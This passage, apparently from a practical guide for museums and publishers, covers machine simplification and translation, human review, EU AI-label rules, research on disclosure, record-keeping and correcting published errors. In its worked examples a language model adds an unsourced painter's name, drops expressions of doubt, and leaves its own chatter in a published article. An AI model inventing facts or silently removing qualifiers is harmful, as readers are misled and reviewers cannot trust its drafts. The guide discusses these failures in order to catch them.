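The original label scores about grade 10, the model's version about 4 and the editor's about 5. The formula counts only length, so joining two sentences with "because" raises the score. A museum that required grade 4 or below would have to reject the editor's version, even though it is the better text.

An easy-language version might begin like this:

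> This painting is from a convent.
> Nuns live in a convent.
> We do not know for sure who made the painting.
> Most experts think Margarethe Voss made it.
> Some experts think her brother Anton made it.

The editor could reasonably stop there and leave out the sale. Dropping a whole topic shortens the text with less risk of making it false than dropping half of one. In its guide, the ministry asks people to select the important parts of a long text before the model starts, because it considers people better at this than AI programs.

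### Tests of machine-simplified text

In the largest recent experiment, readers understood somewhat more when a model had simplified the text. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 excerpts from medical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computer science. The researchers, who work at Google, used Gemini to simplify the excerpts. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read originals, simplified versions or both, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each text. People who saw only the simplified text answered 48.2% correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals.

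Gains varied widely by subject. Readers of medical research gained 14.6 percentage points, finance 5.5, aerospace and computer science 3.8, and law 3.5. The overall gain was about the same when people answered without the text in view, which is encouraging for museums, where visitors walk on after reading. But readers of the simplified versions still got more than half the questions wrong, and with five answers to choose from, guessing would have got 20% right.

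That list of gains does not include biology or the combined subject of literature and philosophy. Given the average, any improvement in these two subjects was presumably small, yet readers became significantly more confident in both. Literature and philosophy is the closest of the six subjects to an exhibition text. A museum that asks visitors only whether a simpler label seemed clear could therefore get a good result without helping them understand more.

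The experiment gives some evidence that the simplified versions kept the original meaning. People wrote the questions without seeing those versions, so if the model had dropped the fact in question, readers would have found it harder to answer. But two questions per text can't cover every qualifier, such as "probably". To check finer detail, Guidroz and colleagues used a second model, which split each original into single claims, looked for each one in the new version and added up penalties. The penalty was 4 points for a false addition, 2 for a lost nuance and 1 for a lost detail.

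The researchers divided the total penalty by ten, subtracted it from a readability rating between 1 and 10, and kept the instructions that scored best. Each lost nuance therefore lowered the score by 0.2 points, so a version could lose five and still score the same if it was rated one point more readable. The researchers chose these weights by their own judgement. A museum could use the same method but set a much higher penalty for removing an expression of doubt, or reject any version that removes one.

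The study also supports ISO's caution about readability formulas. Changes in the Flesch-Kincaid score had only a limited correlation with people's ratings of how easy the texts were to understand, so the researchers built their own measure from human ratings of 129 pairs of texts.

All this evidence is about plain language. The participants were adults who spoke English natively or as their main language, and they weren't recruited for having trouble reading. For easy language, Guidroz and colleagues cite German tests with 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 in a control group. A group that small can show which sentences readers have trouble with, but it can't measure a modest gain. If 18 people each answered ten questions on an original text and ten on a simplified one, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 10 percentage points, more than twice the average gain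 in Google's experiment.

Several easy-language offices worked on the ministry's guide, and one of them had the text and pictures tested before publication. The guide says that there is little experience with AI in this field and that its advice may change. According to the guide, AI programs follow the rules for words and sentences well and are useful for a first draft, but still make too many mistakes to be used on their own.

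### What the expert sees and what the reader sees

The guide calls for review by both people with learning difficulties and subject experts. People with learning difficulties, like most museum visitors, often don't know the subject well enough to find factual errors. An expert who has studied altarpieces for twenty years can find those errors but no longer notices that "altarpiece" is a hard word. The first three errors below are the guide's examples, and the last two come from the panel.

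| Error | Subject expert | Target reader |
|---|---|---|
| "500 severely disabled people are unemployed" becomes "There are 500 people with disabilities. These people have no work" | Knows that there are far more | Has no reason to doubt it |
| The official name of a benefit becomes a vague description of it | Misses the term at once | Understands the sentence but wouldn't know what to ask for at the office |
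| "Owls are in danger" becomes "Owls are dangerous" | Knows it's wrong | May find it odd and ask |
| "Altarpiece" has no explanation | Reads past it | Stops |
| The reason for the sale is missing | Sees it if she compares both versions | Can't know there was a reason |

The owls show that the division isn't absolute. The guide encourages testers to speak up when something seems strange and to ask whether important information is missing. This gives the museum a second safeguard, but it can't count on testers to catch an error that sounds normal.

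For a text that will stay in use, the ministry's process starts with a machine draft. A translator trained in easy language then checks that the draft is accurate, complete and follows the rules. Finally, a test group tries the text, which must already have its pictures and layout in place. A museum can adapt this process as follows.

1. An editor chooses what the version will cover, preferably after asking target readers what they want to know.
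2. The model drafts from the approved text, and the editor corrects the language.
3. The subject expert compares the draft with the approved text, looking especially for lost doubts and lost causes.
4. The editor adds pictures and layout.
5. Target readers test the result.
6. The expert checks whatever changed after the test.

The last step matters, although it isn't among the ministry's three. If a tester stumbles over "Some experts think" and the editor deletes the line, readers will again not be told that the attribution is disputed. The expert should check the text before the test group sees it, so that people with learning difficulties don't spend an afternoon on sentences that are wrong.

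Testers should explain the text in their own words or answer a question about it, rather than say whether they liked it. For the panel, the question could be "Who made this painting?" A tester who answers "Margarethe" has missed that this is uncertain, even though the label includes the doubt. Guidroz and colleagues learned from pilot studies that testers given long texts search them for the answer, and that people who already know the subject distort the result. Typed answers were often too short to be useful, so a conversation in the gallery may work better.

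The ministry allows one exception to the test group requirement, for urgent and important messages that people need only briefly, such as a storm warning. Someone must still check the facts, and readers must be told in a note that an AI program wrote the text and that no test group has seen it. In a museum, a notice about a broken lift could reasonably qualify, but texts about the permanent collection would not, even if the department is behind schedule.

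Museums may find it easier to arrange review by experts than by readers. *Making Conservation Visible, AI-Assisted Content Generation for Museum Exhibitions* (Kapsokoli, 2025) describes how ChatGPT turned conservation reports on two objects at the Archaeological Museum of Eleusis in Greece into short video scripts. Conservation staff approved everything, but no visitors had tested the result. One script was meant to suit both adults and children, and conservators can't judge whether it does without testing it with visitors.

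### Wikimedia's summaries

In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, tried to offer simpler text on a much larger scale. *Simple Article Summaries*, the project's page on MediaWiki, explains that Wikipedia articles are long and written well above the average adult's reading level. Volunteers already write simpler articles by hand for Simple English Wikipedia and the Basque Txikipedia. These projects exist in only a few languages and have been hard to expand, partly because editors feel they are writing the same article twice.

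The foundation had run two small tests. In the first, eight people tried a machine-written summary of the introduction to the article on dopamine. They found it easy to use and trusted it highly. In the second, a browser extension offered summaries on 10,198 page views over two weeks in December 2024, and users opened 825 summaries, or about 8%. Three-quarters of the 101 responses to a survey question described the summary as useful.

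These tests measured interest, ease of use and trust, but not whether readers understood dopamine any better or how often a summary was wrong. High trust is a little worrying here, because the summaries in the browser test were tagged as not verified by editors.

The foundation next planned a two-week trial in June 2025, in which about 10% of visitors to the mobile site could opt in to the summaries. It wanted more than 4% of readers to open them, with no drop in how long people stayed or how many pages they read. Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea* reports that volunteers' comments ranged from "Yuck" to "Grinning with horror". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who feared "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Editors also complained that the foundation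 had left them out. The foundation said it had discussed the idea, but the discussion it linked to had only one participant, a foundation employee.

The foundation halted the trial before it began. 404 Media wrongly described an experiment that had already shown summaries to users, and Engadget made the same mistake before correcting it. 24tv.ua's *Wikipedia заборонила публікацію матеріалів, згенерованих ШІ* gives low accuracy as another reason for the halt, but any evidence of that must have come from the earlier prototypes, because the trial never ran.

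The most important objection was about control. Each summary would have appeared at the top of an article that volunteers had argued over line by line, and they had no way to edit it. The foundation planned to work out later how editors might verify summaries. It had some reason to wait, because although editors at a 2024 conference session had asked for control over machine-written text, most groups preferred to correct it after publication rather than do a lot of work beforehand. But the trial would not have let them correct the published summaries. The summaries were also written in advance, so if an editor had fixed an error in the article, the same error could have remained in the summary.

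The foundation told Engadget that it was still assessing the feedback and had no current plans to continue the experiment. It told 404 Media that it would not introduce a summary feature without involving editors, and it doesn't appear to have restarted the trial since. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers banned most AI-generated text in articles.

The editors were right about control, but readers who can't follow the article on dopamine are no better off. A smaller project might have suited both sides. Reviewing summaries of the 500 most-read difficult articles, at ten minutes each, would take volunteers about 83 hours. They could also edit each summary like any other part of the page.

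### Three ways to translate

A person translating from scratch reads every sentence of the original and decides how to phrase it. A post-editor corrects a machine translation. Machine translations can also be published without review, in which case nobody reads the text before the public does. The garbled English version of Maccaferri's article on Italian museums suggests what can result.

Post-editing works only if the editor compares the translation with the original, because a fluent mistranslation looks fine to someone who reads only the translation. An editor who spends two minutes a page on a 300-page novel takes ten hours, which is enough to proofread the translation but hardly enough to check it against the original.

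Most accuracy figures for AI translation come from companies that sell it, and even at the accuracy they claim, a book would need a lot of correcting. In Publishers Weekly's *AI Translation Race Accelerates* (2025), Freeman of the vendor GlobeScribe claims 98% accuracy. Nathan of the vendor Ailaysa replies, in effect, that even 99% would leave 900 wrong words in a 300-page book, which nobody would publish. If a post-editor caught 70% of the 900, the rate assumed earlier for a reviewer of labels, 270 would remain, or nearly one a page. At 98% accuracy, 540 would remain. Some of these errors would be trivial, and human translators make mistakes too, so a publisher needs to count the errors in both kinds of translation before comparing them.

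People disagree about whether post-editing saves time. In The Bookseller's *Translators voice concern over S&S-owned publisher's disastrous decision*, Louise Rogers Lalaurie, who has translated 15 novels from French, says that post-editing takes so long that the result can cost more than a good human translation. She has an interest in the answer, as the vendors do, but her claim is plausible for prose in which every sentence needs rethinking, and much less so for repetitive text such as forty labels that all say "oil on canvas". A publisher can test this on its own books with two chapters and two translators of similar skill. One translates the first chapter from scratch and post-edits the second, the other does the reverse, and both record their hours.

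The effect on style is harder to measure. A post-editor starts from an existing sentence that is usually acceptable. She will correct it if it's wrong, but if she is paid by the word, she has little reason to replace it with a better one. Over a whole novel, this could leave the characters sounding alike, even if no sentence contains an error. A reader who compares both sample chapters without knowing which is which would be a fairer judge than either translator.

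### Publishers' trials and translators' objections

In late 2024, the Dutch publisher VBK, which Simon & Schuster had bought earlier that year, announced a limited trial of AI translation into English. According to Publishers Weekly's *Dutch Publisher's AI Translation Plan Sparks Industry Concern*, the trial covered fewer than ten books, all commercial fiction whose English rights VBK had not sold and didn't expect to sell. The authors had been asked for permission, and the translations would go through one round of editing. PEN America, the American writers' organisation, condemned the plan, and translators warned that it could damage reputations. VBK answered that "it all starts and ends with human action".

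That reply gives little assurance, because it would still be true if a person only started the translation and approved the result. VBK's better argument is that these books would otherwise have no English edition. In The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature* (2025), Valentino, who is otherwise critical, sees similar potential for books from small literary presses, provided the editing is good. But a poor first translation may be the only one the book ever gets, and English readers will blame the author for the prose.

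Harlequin's French division can't use that argument, because it already had translators. Publishers Lunch (2026) reports that translators for its Azur line of short romances learned in November that the books would be machine-translated. The company Fluent Planet runs the system and hires freelance editors to proofread the results. 404 Media's *HarperCollins Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels* quotes two French translators' groups, which call on writers, publishing workers and readers to refuse such books and defend "human texts, created by human beings, in dignified working conditions". The academic publisher Taylor & Francis had announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to translate books into English, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*.

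Supporters such as Casten Carlberg, in The Markup, say that translators will keep a role as post-editors. Translators who object are partly defending their income, which is reasonable, since the PEN America report found them underpaid already. They also have a point about quality, because a publisher that switches to post-editing to save money will probably pay for fewer hours, and whether anyone compares the translation with the original depends on those hours. Others object on principle. In Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*, Ian Giles, who chairs the Translators Association in Britain, calls Audible's plans for AI narration and translation of audiobooks a "shortcut". Better models may resolve the complaint about errors, but people who want a human to have chosen the words will still object.

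Publishers may be running more trials than they admit. Freeman told Publishers Weekly that the five largest trade publishers are all testing AI translation, but he sells AI translations and benefits from the impression that everyone is buying them.

### When the editor can't read the translation

Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026) reports that English Wikipedia's exception for machine translation covers only editors who can check the result against the original. Spanish Wikipedia makes no such exception, according to 24tv.ua. A museum editor who wrote an English label knows what it means, but usually can't read the Turkish version to check it.

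She still controls a good deal. She decides which texts to translate and can remove ambiguities from the original first. ISO notes that plain texts are more efficient to translate. She can supply a list of names and technical terms with approved translations. She can also check some things without knowing the language, such as whether any dates, figures, names or paragraphs are missing.

She can also have a different system translate the text back into English. This may reveal a dropped sentence or a missing "not", but it can also hide errors. Suppose the English label says "The sitter is unknown", meaning the person in the portrait, and the German version says "Der Sitter ist unbekannt". In German, a "Sitter" minds children or pets, but the sentence translates back as "The sitter is unknown", which matches the original exactly. She also wouldn't learn whether the German text addresses visitors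 as "du" or "Sie", because both become "you". Translating back can introduce errors too, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the German is wrong, but it is a reason to ask someone.

Her control over the text itself ends there. She can sign off the Turkish label, but she can't tell whether it is correct, natural or insulting. If the label concerns a matter of public interest, her checks probably wouldn't count as human review under the European Commission's definition, which requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge. The museum needs a person who reads both languages, has time to compare the texts and can stop publication. The editor can test that person's work without knowing Turkish, by changing a date and deleting a sentence in a few translations, then checking whether the reviewer reports the errors.

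A museum that can afford such a reviewer for only three of its twelve languages could have people translate safety notices and texts about contested objects into all twelve, post-edit ordinary labels in those three, and leave the rest of the website to visitors' own translation tools. Those visitors may get the same sentences the museum would have generated, but they will know the museum hasn't checked them.

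## Labelling AI use, keeping records and correcting mistakes

Visitors who translate a label with their own tool know that the museum hasn't checked the result, but when the museum publishes a machine-drafted text, they rely on the museum to tell them how it was produced and whether anyone checked it. Staff need more detail, because someone will eventually have to reuse or correct the text. An institution should therefore publish a short notice for readers and keep both a catalogue entry and a fuller internal file.

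### One inn sign, three records

Of the five sentences on the swan sign's label, two are still in the model's words. The curator reworded one and wrote the other two herself. The notice for visitors could read:

> A language model drafted this text. On 14 September 2026 a curator checked it against the museum's records and rewrote more than half of it. If you find a mistake, please tell the front desk.

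This leaves out the model's name and version, which few visitors could use. The catalogue entry needs both because it serves people who will reuse the text, such as a web editor or another museum that borrows the sign.

| Catalogue field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Wall label for the Swan inn sign, version 2 |
| AI's part | First draft |
| Model and version | Scribe 4.2 (a fictional model) |
| Sources | 1841 account book page, 1926 register, Mrs Cobb's letter, 1987 conservation report |
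| Reviewer | Curator of social history |
| Date of review | 14 September 2026 |
| Extent of change | Two sentences kept, one reworded, two new |

The museum can't rely on the model's developer to mark the text. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to hide a watermark in generated text, but exempts anything shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which is longer than most wall labels. The European Commission also notes in the Code that free-form text can't carry metadata, so a label that someone copies from a web page brings no record with it.

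Catalogues also hold individual facts suggested by a model. Project SPOT, at Edge Hill University in England, uses AI to identify smaller objects within photographs of artefacts and suggest catalogue data about them. Curators then accept, amend or reject the suggestions. For the inn sign, such a tool might suggest "swan", "water" and "boat". If the curator rejects "boat", the catalogue should store the rejection too, or the tool may suggest it again the next time it runs.

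SPOT's researchers have considered showing AI's involvement on an object's web page and in its metadata. The AI Act's disclosure rule exempts reviewed text, although they describe it as covering any content that AI has generated or influenced. Marking AI's involvement in each field is still useful, because a curator who learns that a model was faulty can find all its suggestions with one search.

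The internal file has to let someone reconstruct what happened.

| Internal field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and instruction | Scribe 4.2, label instruction version 7 |
| Sources | Scans of all four documents, as the model received them |
| Texts | Draft and published version, both in full |
| Extent of change, with reasons | Cut Thomas Hale and 1836 (no source); added the repainting (the draft drew attention to the neck) |
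| Checks | 12 claims traced; quotation compared with the handwritten letter |
| Reviewer and approver | Ruth Amsel, curator; Paul Deng, head of collections |
| Date and time spent | 14 September 2026, 40 minutes |
| Later reports | None |

The Code doesn't require files on individual reviews, and they take time. If an editor has 80 hours a month to review 600 texts, and each file takes two minutes, she will spend 20 hours, a quarter of her review time, on paperwork. Software can fill in most of the fields, including the comparison of the draft with the published version. The reviewer should only have to type her reasons and checks. One file can cover a whole batch of image descriptions and list the ones somebody changed.

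Some tools record far more. In *HUMANLY*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a writing platform that logs typing, pasting and AI assistance, then issues a signed certificate that readers can inspect. They rightly argue that a finished text can't show whether a person wrote it and a machine polished it or the reverse. In their user study, with 30 people in each role, those who inspected the certificates rated them 4.36 out of 5 on fairness and trust. Writers rated their own experience 3.73, and some felt uneasy about being recorded in such detail. A museum that already keeps its drafts doesn't need to log keystrokes, but the time a reviewer spent is worth recording because she can point to it if a manager later blames her for an error.

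### The EU label

The swan label doesn't legally need a notice because a curator reviewed it. For texts on matters of public interest that nobody reviewed, the Code specifies the design of the AI label. Its main element is the capital letters "AI", in English unless national language law prevents this. Institutions may design their own AI label to the same specifications or use a free icon. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* offers a basic "AI" icon and two with an added word, "generated" or "modified".

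The "generated" label is for text with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from the prompt. The "modified" label is for human writing that AI partly changed. A machine draft that a curator corrected fits neither description, so a museum that voluntarily labels such a text should use the basic icon and add its own explanation.

The Commission tested several designs with users in a number of member states. People noticed all of them easily, but the versions with an added word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Respondents said that explicit text left less doubt about what they were looking at. The Code gives no figures, so the size of the improvement isn't clear. The abbreviation "AI" also has a weakness in Europe, where a French reader may know it as "IA" and a German reader as "KI".

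The label for a text can go above it, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning. Readers must be able to notice it without clicking on anything, at the latest when they first see the text. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) rules out placing the label in terms of use or under layers of menus, although the name of whoever holds editorial responsibility may go in the terms and conditions. If only part of a text is machine-written, the institution can label just that part.

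The one special rule for exhibitions lets a gallery use the entrance ticket or leaflet to disclose that an artwork contains a deepfake. The Code doesn't extend this to texts, so a museum with unreviewed AI-generated panel text about a looted collection should put the notice on the panel.

The label also has to be accessible. The Code requires that assistive technology can detect it and that it has enough contrast for people with poor or colour-deficient sight. An icon on a web page therefore needs a text alternative. The guidelines add that the wording must suit children or people with disabilities if the institution can expect them in the audience. "A computer program wrote this text" would serve many of them better than the letters "AI". The Code's rules for spoken disclaimers apply to deepfakes, but an audio guide that reads out an unreviewed text should also speak the notice first, since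 a listener can't see an icon.

### "AI-generated", or what a person checked

A bare "AI-generated" label on the swan sign would mislead readers, because the curator wrote or reworded three of the five sentences. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, summarise research showing that such labels often lead people to think AI wrote the entire text. In a submission to the EU's AI Office, their research programme, AlgoSoc, adds that readers who see the label on a news headline assume that no person supervised the work.

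The wording of an AI label changes how credible readers find a text. An experiment with 415 participants compared the labels "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". Readers found a message least credible when it was labelled "AI-generated" and most credible when it was labelled "AI-influenced". The label didn't affect how credible they found the blog or news agency that published the message. Because softer wording makes the message more credible, institutions have an incentive to choose the softest label, even though "AI-influenced" could describe almost anything.

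Helberger and colleagues recommend saying how AI was used, what sources informed the text and which editorial standards apply. A label that says what a person checked is also easier to verify than one that says only "AI-assisted". If the museum writes that a curator compared the text with its records, a journalist or an inspector can ask to see the file.

The notice could become a stock phrase that doesn't reflect how carefully a text was checked. A museum that prints "checked by a curator" under 600 texts a month, when the curator skimmed most of them, deceives readers more than if it printed no notice. Publishing software can reduce this risk by generating the notice from the internal file. If the file lists neither a reviewer nor any checks, the software should print "Nobody at the museum has checked this text yet."

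### What people say they want

In January 2026 the American Alliance of Museums asked 2,045 US adults two questions about AI. They were a cross-section of the population, so many of them rarely or never visit museums. The first question, about museum content and AI, was "Which of the following best describes your expectations?" Respondents chose one of four answers, shortened here.

| Answer | Share |
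|---|---|
| People should develop everything, emails included | 43% |
| AI is fine for emails and general website text, but not for exhibition text | 29% |
| AI is fine for brainstorming exhibition text, but not for writing it | 19% |
| Staff may use AI whenever they want | 9% |

The Alliance adds up the first two answers and concludes that over 70% want no AI in exhibitions. That slightly overstates the result, since someone who chose the second answer might accept AI for brainstorming. It is safer to say that 91% chose an answer that excludes AI-written exhibition text. But none of the answers included a curator checking the draft, so the survey can't show how many people would accept an AI draft after a proper review.

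The second question was whether people want to know if a museum uses AI to write any content, such as emails or exhibition text. Among respondents, 45% wanted to know every time, 36% wanted to know about exhibitions but not about emails or general website text, and 19% didn't need to know. So 81% wanted a museum to tell them when AI has helped to write an exhibition. Younger adults were more likely to expect people to do everything, and older adults were more likely to want disclosure.

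News readers also ask for disclosure. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail news articles gave about AI's part in writing them. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Most of those who preferred a one-line disclosure still wanted to be able to open the details.

Respondents give up nothing by choosing any of these answers. A person who ticks "every time" in a survey may walk past the notice in the gallery without reading it, and the survey doesn't measure whether the notice would change her opinion of the exhibition.

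### What labels do to readers

Experiments that measure behaviour or belief find smaller and stranger effects than the surveys suggest. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, and with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. But participants remembered poorly where the picture came from, so many may not have taken in the label. The result suggests that a museum can add a small notice without losing many readers, partly because many will overlook it.

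*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that labels didn't make arguments less persuasive. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) reports that more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label, so inattention doesn't explain this result.

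Labels have a larger negative effect when researchers ask people to rate a text. Helberger and colleagues report that a label tends to lower the perceived quality and credibility of news and political content, whatever its actual quality. This is compatible with the persuasion result, because a reader can think less of a text and still believe it. An AI label could therefore hurt a museum's reputation somewhat without making visitors more careful about the facts.

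In one experiment, AI labels made readers' judgements worse. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts with and without a label disclosing AI use. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that the label lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones, even among readers interested in the subject. Lin warns that the study used only text, in a Chinese platform setting, and that attitudes to AI may differ elsewhere. He proposes adding a disclaimer to the label, but this would still need testing.

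Labelling some items as AI-generated also changes how people see the rest. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, describes a study of AI labels on images. Participants were more likely to believe unlabelled content, even when it was false, and more likely to doubt labelled content that was true. A museum that labels only its AI-drafted texts could therefore lead visitors to trust its other texts more, including old ones that nobody has checked for decades.

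None of these experiments took place in a museum, and none tested a notice that says a curator checked the text against records. A museum could test this by showing half its web visitors the bare label and half the fuller notice for a month, then asking both groups a factual question and how much they trust the text. The test should include a few texts that correctly express doubt, to see whether readers in either group recognise that doubt.

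### When honesty costs trust

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) described a paradox in which readers want publishers to disclose AI use, but disclosure can make them trust the publisher less. A manager might conclude that a museum with a careful review process should not disclose AI use, because the label would lead visitors to doubt accurate texts.

The better argument for disclosing AI use is that 81% of people in the Alliance's survey want to know about AI in exhibitions. A museum that hides it disregards that wish, even if nobody ever finds out. Another argument is that visitors will feel deceived if they find out later. That is a real risk for a famous writer's essay, but a weak argument about forty labels for pots, where discovery is unlikely.

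Others blame the wording of the notice. If trust falls because readers wrongly assume that no person was involved, a fuller notice could plausibly recover some of it, but *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* gives reason for caution. Not every disclosure in that experiment reduced trust, but the paper still describes a trade-off between readers' desire for more transparency and their trust in the article. A long notice may remind readers of what could have gone wrong. Trusting News' *New research*, from a project with 10 newsrooms that already used AI regularly, likewise found that disclosures can both help and hurt. The sensible compromise is one or two sentences beside the text, with a link to the details.

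Lower trust may also be the right response, since visitors have good reason to trust an unreviewed description less than a reviewed one. However, Lin and Zhang's participants became more suspicious of the wrong posts, without becoming more accurate. According to the Code, its label is meant to tell people where content came from, not whether to trust it, so the museum has to provide any information about reliability in its own words.

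The reply in Toff and Simon's title, "Or they could just not use it?", deserves more attention. If a museum would be embarrassed to put an AI notice beside a text, it can have a person write that text. For wall labels, this adds only minutes of work. But when a museum has tens of thousands of images to describe, missing descriptions would harm blind readers more than an honest notice would harm the museum. Having to disclose AI use can therefore help a museum decide whether that use is worthwhile.

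Readers would start to ignore notices if every use of AI carried one. It seems reasonable to disclose when a model wrote or rewrote sentences that readers see, but not when it only corrected commas. The 45% who want to know every time might disagree, so the museum should publish this rule on its website, where they can at least find out what the absence of a notice means.

### Two newspapers and their columnists

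In August 2026 the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal each learned that an outside columnist had used AI without saying so. Tobitt describes how differently they responded.

The Financial Times kept Ricardo Hausmann's column online and placed its note about the condensed draft at the top. In the note, the paper also says that its code prohibits using AI in writing. The code allows exceptions, but they must meet certain conditions and be approved.

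The Journal defended Stanley Druckenmiller's article. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said the question is whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Druckenmiller said much the same: "My name is on the piece. It's my message." He confirmed his use of AI in an interview with NOTUS. The Journal has not published rules on AI for contributors.

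The Financial Times told readers of the column what had happened, but its note focused on the broken rule and left open whether AI had changed the argument. Gigot addressed the argument, but in a statement that someone reading the article might never see. Editors could have done both in a note at the top, saying that the author used AI to write the piece and that they are satisfied the argument is his own.

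Gigot's test suits a financier's opinion on bond buybacks, because readers want to know what he thinks and care little about his prose, but it suits criticism badly. In an exhibition review, the choice of words is a large part of the judgement, and a reader who values a critic's prose has been misled if a machine supplied it. A cultural magazine should therefore stay closer to the Financial Times's approach, publishing a rule on AI use and asking each contributor about it at submission. It needn't go as far as the Australian site Crikey, which took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, or the Sydney Morning Herald, which removed an academic's article. Removal makes sense for invented facts or copied passages. For a breach of process, the magazine can keep the article up and add a note, so that readers can judge the text for themselves.

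### Correcting a published text

The notice beside each text should show where to report a mistake. Reports should go to a shared inbox that at least two people read. The New York Times took two weeks to correct an invented quotation, partly because a reader had reported it to the journalist's little-used social media account. Visitors who can't use the reporting form should be able to phone or speak to staff.

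Readers may also report a wrong or missing AI label. The Code encourages signatories to offer a channel for these reports and requires them to investigate substantiated ones and fix violations without undue delay. In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can also complain to the national authority. HGI's *AI labels in practice* warns that mislabelling would have serious consequences for trust in labels generally. A notice that wrongly says "checked by a curator" is therefore a fairly bad factual error.

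Whoever reads the report first should sort it by the harm the error could do, before trying to find out who is right.

| Possible harm | Example | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could be hurt or lose a right | False claim of step-free access; restricted knowledge about a sacred object | Take the text down or cover it | Within an hour of reading the report |
| Readers would believe something important that is false | Wrong painter, invented quotation | Check the file, then correct | Two working days |
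| Little or none | Misspelled street | Correct | Next monthly update |

Suppose a local historian writes in to say that the inn's fire was in 1903, and sends a newspaper report from the following morning. The curator checks it and agrees. She changes the wall label and adds a line to the web page: "Corrected on 3 November 2026: the fire was in 1903, not 1902." She also thanks the historian, who may have more information.

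A correction should state the error as well as the correct fact, because some readers have already repeated the error. It should mention AI if a model introduced the error. When Cleveland.com put a reporter's name on an article she hadn't written, its note said that the byline "was added to the story in error" but didn't explain who or what added it. The article now carries the byline of a desk whose own profile says it uses AI tools. If the swan label had gone up with Thomas Hale on it, a better note would say: "An earlier version named Thomas Hale as the painter. A language model added this without evidence, and our review missed it." The note should mention the review because the museum approved the text and shouldn't leave the blame with the software.

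The records then help the museum find the same error elsewhere. The wrong date came from the 1987 conservation report, so the curator searches the catalogue for every text that lists the report as a source. She finds an audio guide script and two translations, and corrects them along with the report's entry in the file. The model did not cause the error, so rereading its other labels would be a waste of time.

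When a label omits a "probably" that was in its source, she needs a different search, because the likely cause is the instruction or the model. She looks for every label drafted with instruction version 7. If there are 240, she might read 40 at random. Finding four faulty ones would suggest about 24 in all, enough to justify reading the other 200. Software can speed this up by listing labels that express no doubt but whose sources contain "probably", "perhaps" or a question mark.

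A simple word search can find some faults, such as leftover AI output. Tobitt mentions an article on Space Daily, a site owned by Brown Brothers Media, that opened with a line from the model saying it had its sources and would now write the article. The company's larger problem, invented authors with false credentials, is taking longer to fix. The company says it began to remove or correct the articles credited to them in May 2026, and the work was still going on in September.

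### When to suspend the workflow

If mistakes keep appearing, correcting them one at a time isn't enough. A museum should decide beforehand what would make it stop publishing machine drafts of a given type, because in the middle of a busy season there will always be a reason to carry on. Reasonable grounds include:

- a published text contains an invented quotation or source, or an error has hurt someone;
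- three or more of 50 recent texts, drawn at random, would mislead a reader on a point that matters;
- reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors that a colleague has planted;
- texts have gone out without the review that their notices describe;
- the supplier has replaced the model, and nobody has rerun the test questions.

Stopping a workflow when a sample of 50 texts contains three or more serious faults is a compromise between missing problems and raising false alarms. If 2% of all texts are seriously faulty, a rate the museum might have been willing to tolerate, it will still stop the workflow about 8% of the time. If 10% are faulty, it will stop the workflow about 89% of the time. A museum that publishes texts about people or disputed property might prefer to stop at one or two faulty texts and accept more false alarms.

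Suspension should cover only the type of text with the problem. A fault in label drafts is no reason to stop describing images, since blind readers would lose those descriptions over an unrelated mistake. Suspension also doesn't correct texts that are already public, so the museum has to decide separately whether to take those down, add a warning or leave them up while staff check them.

Any reviewer should be able to stop the workflow without approval. Before it restarts, someone should identify the cause of the problem, change the instruction, the sources or the reviewers' workload accordingly, and have a curator read a fresh sample of drafts. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should decide whether to restart, not a manager whose targets depend on the number of texts published.
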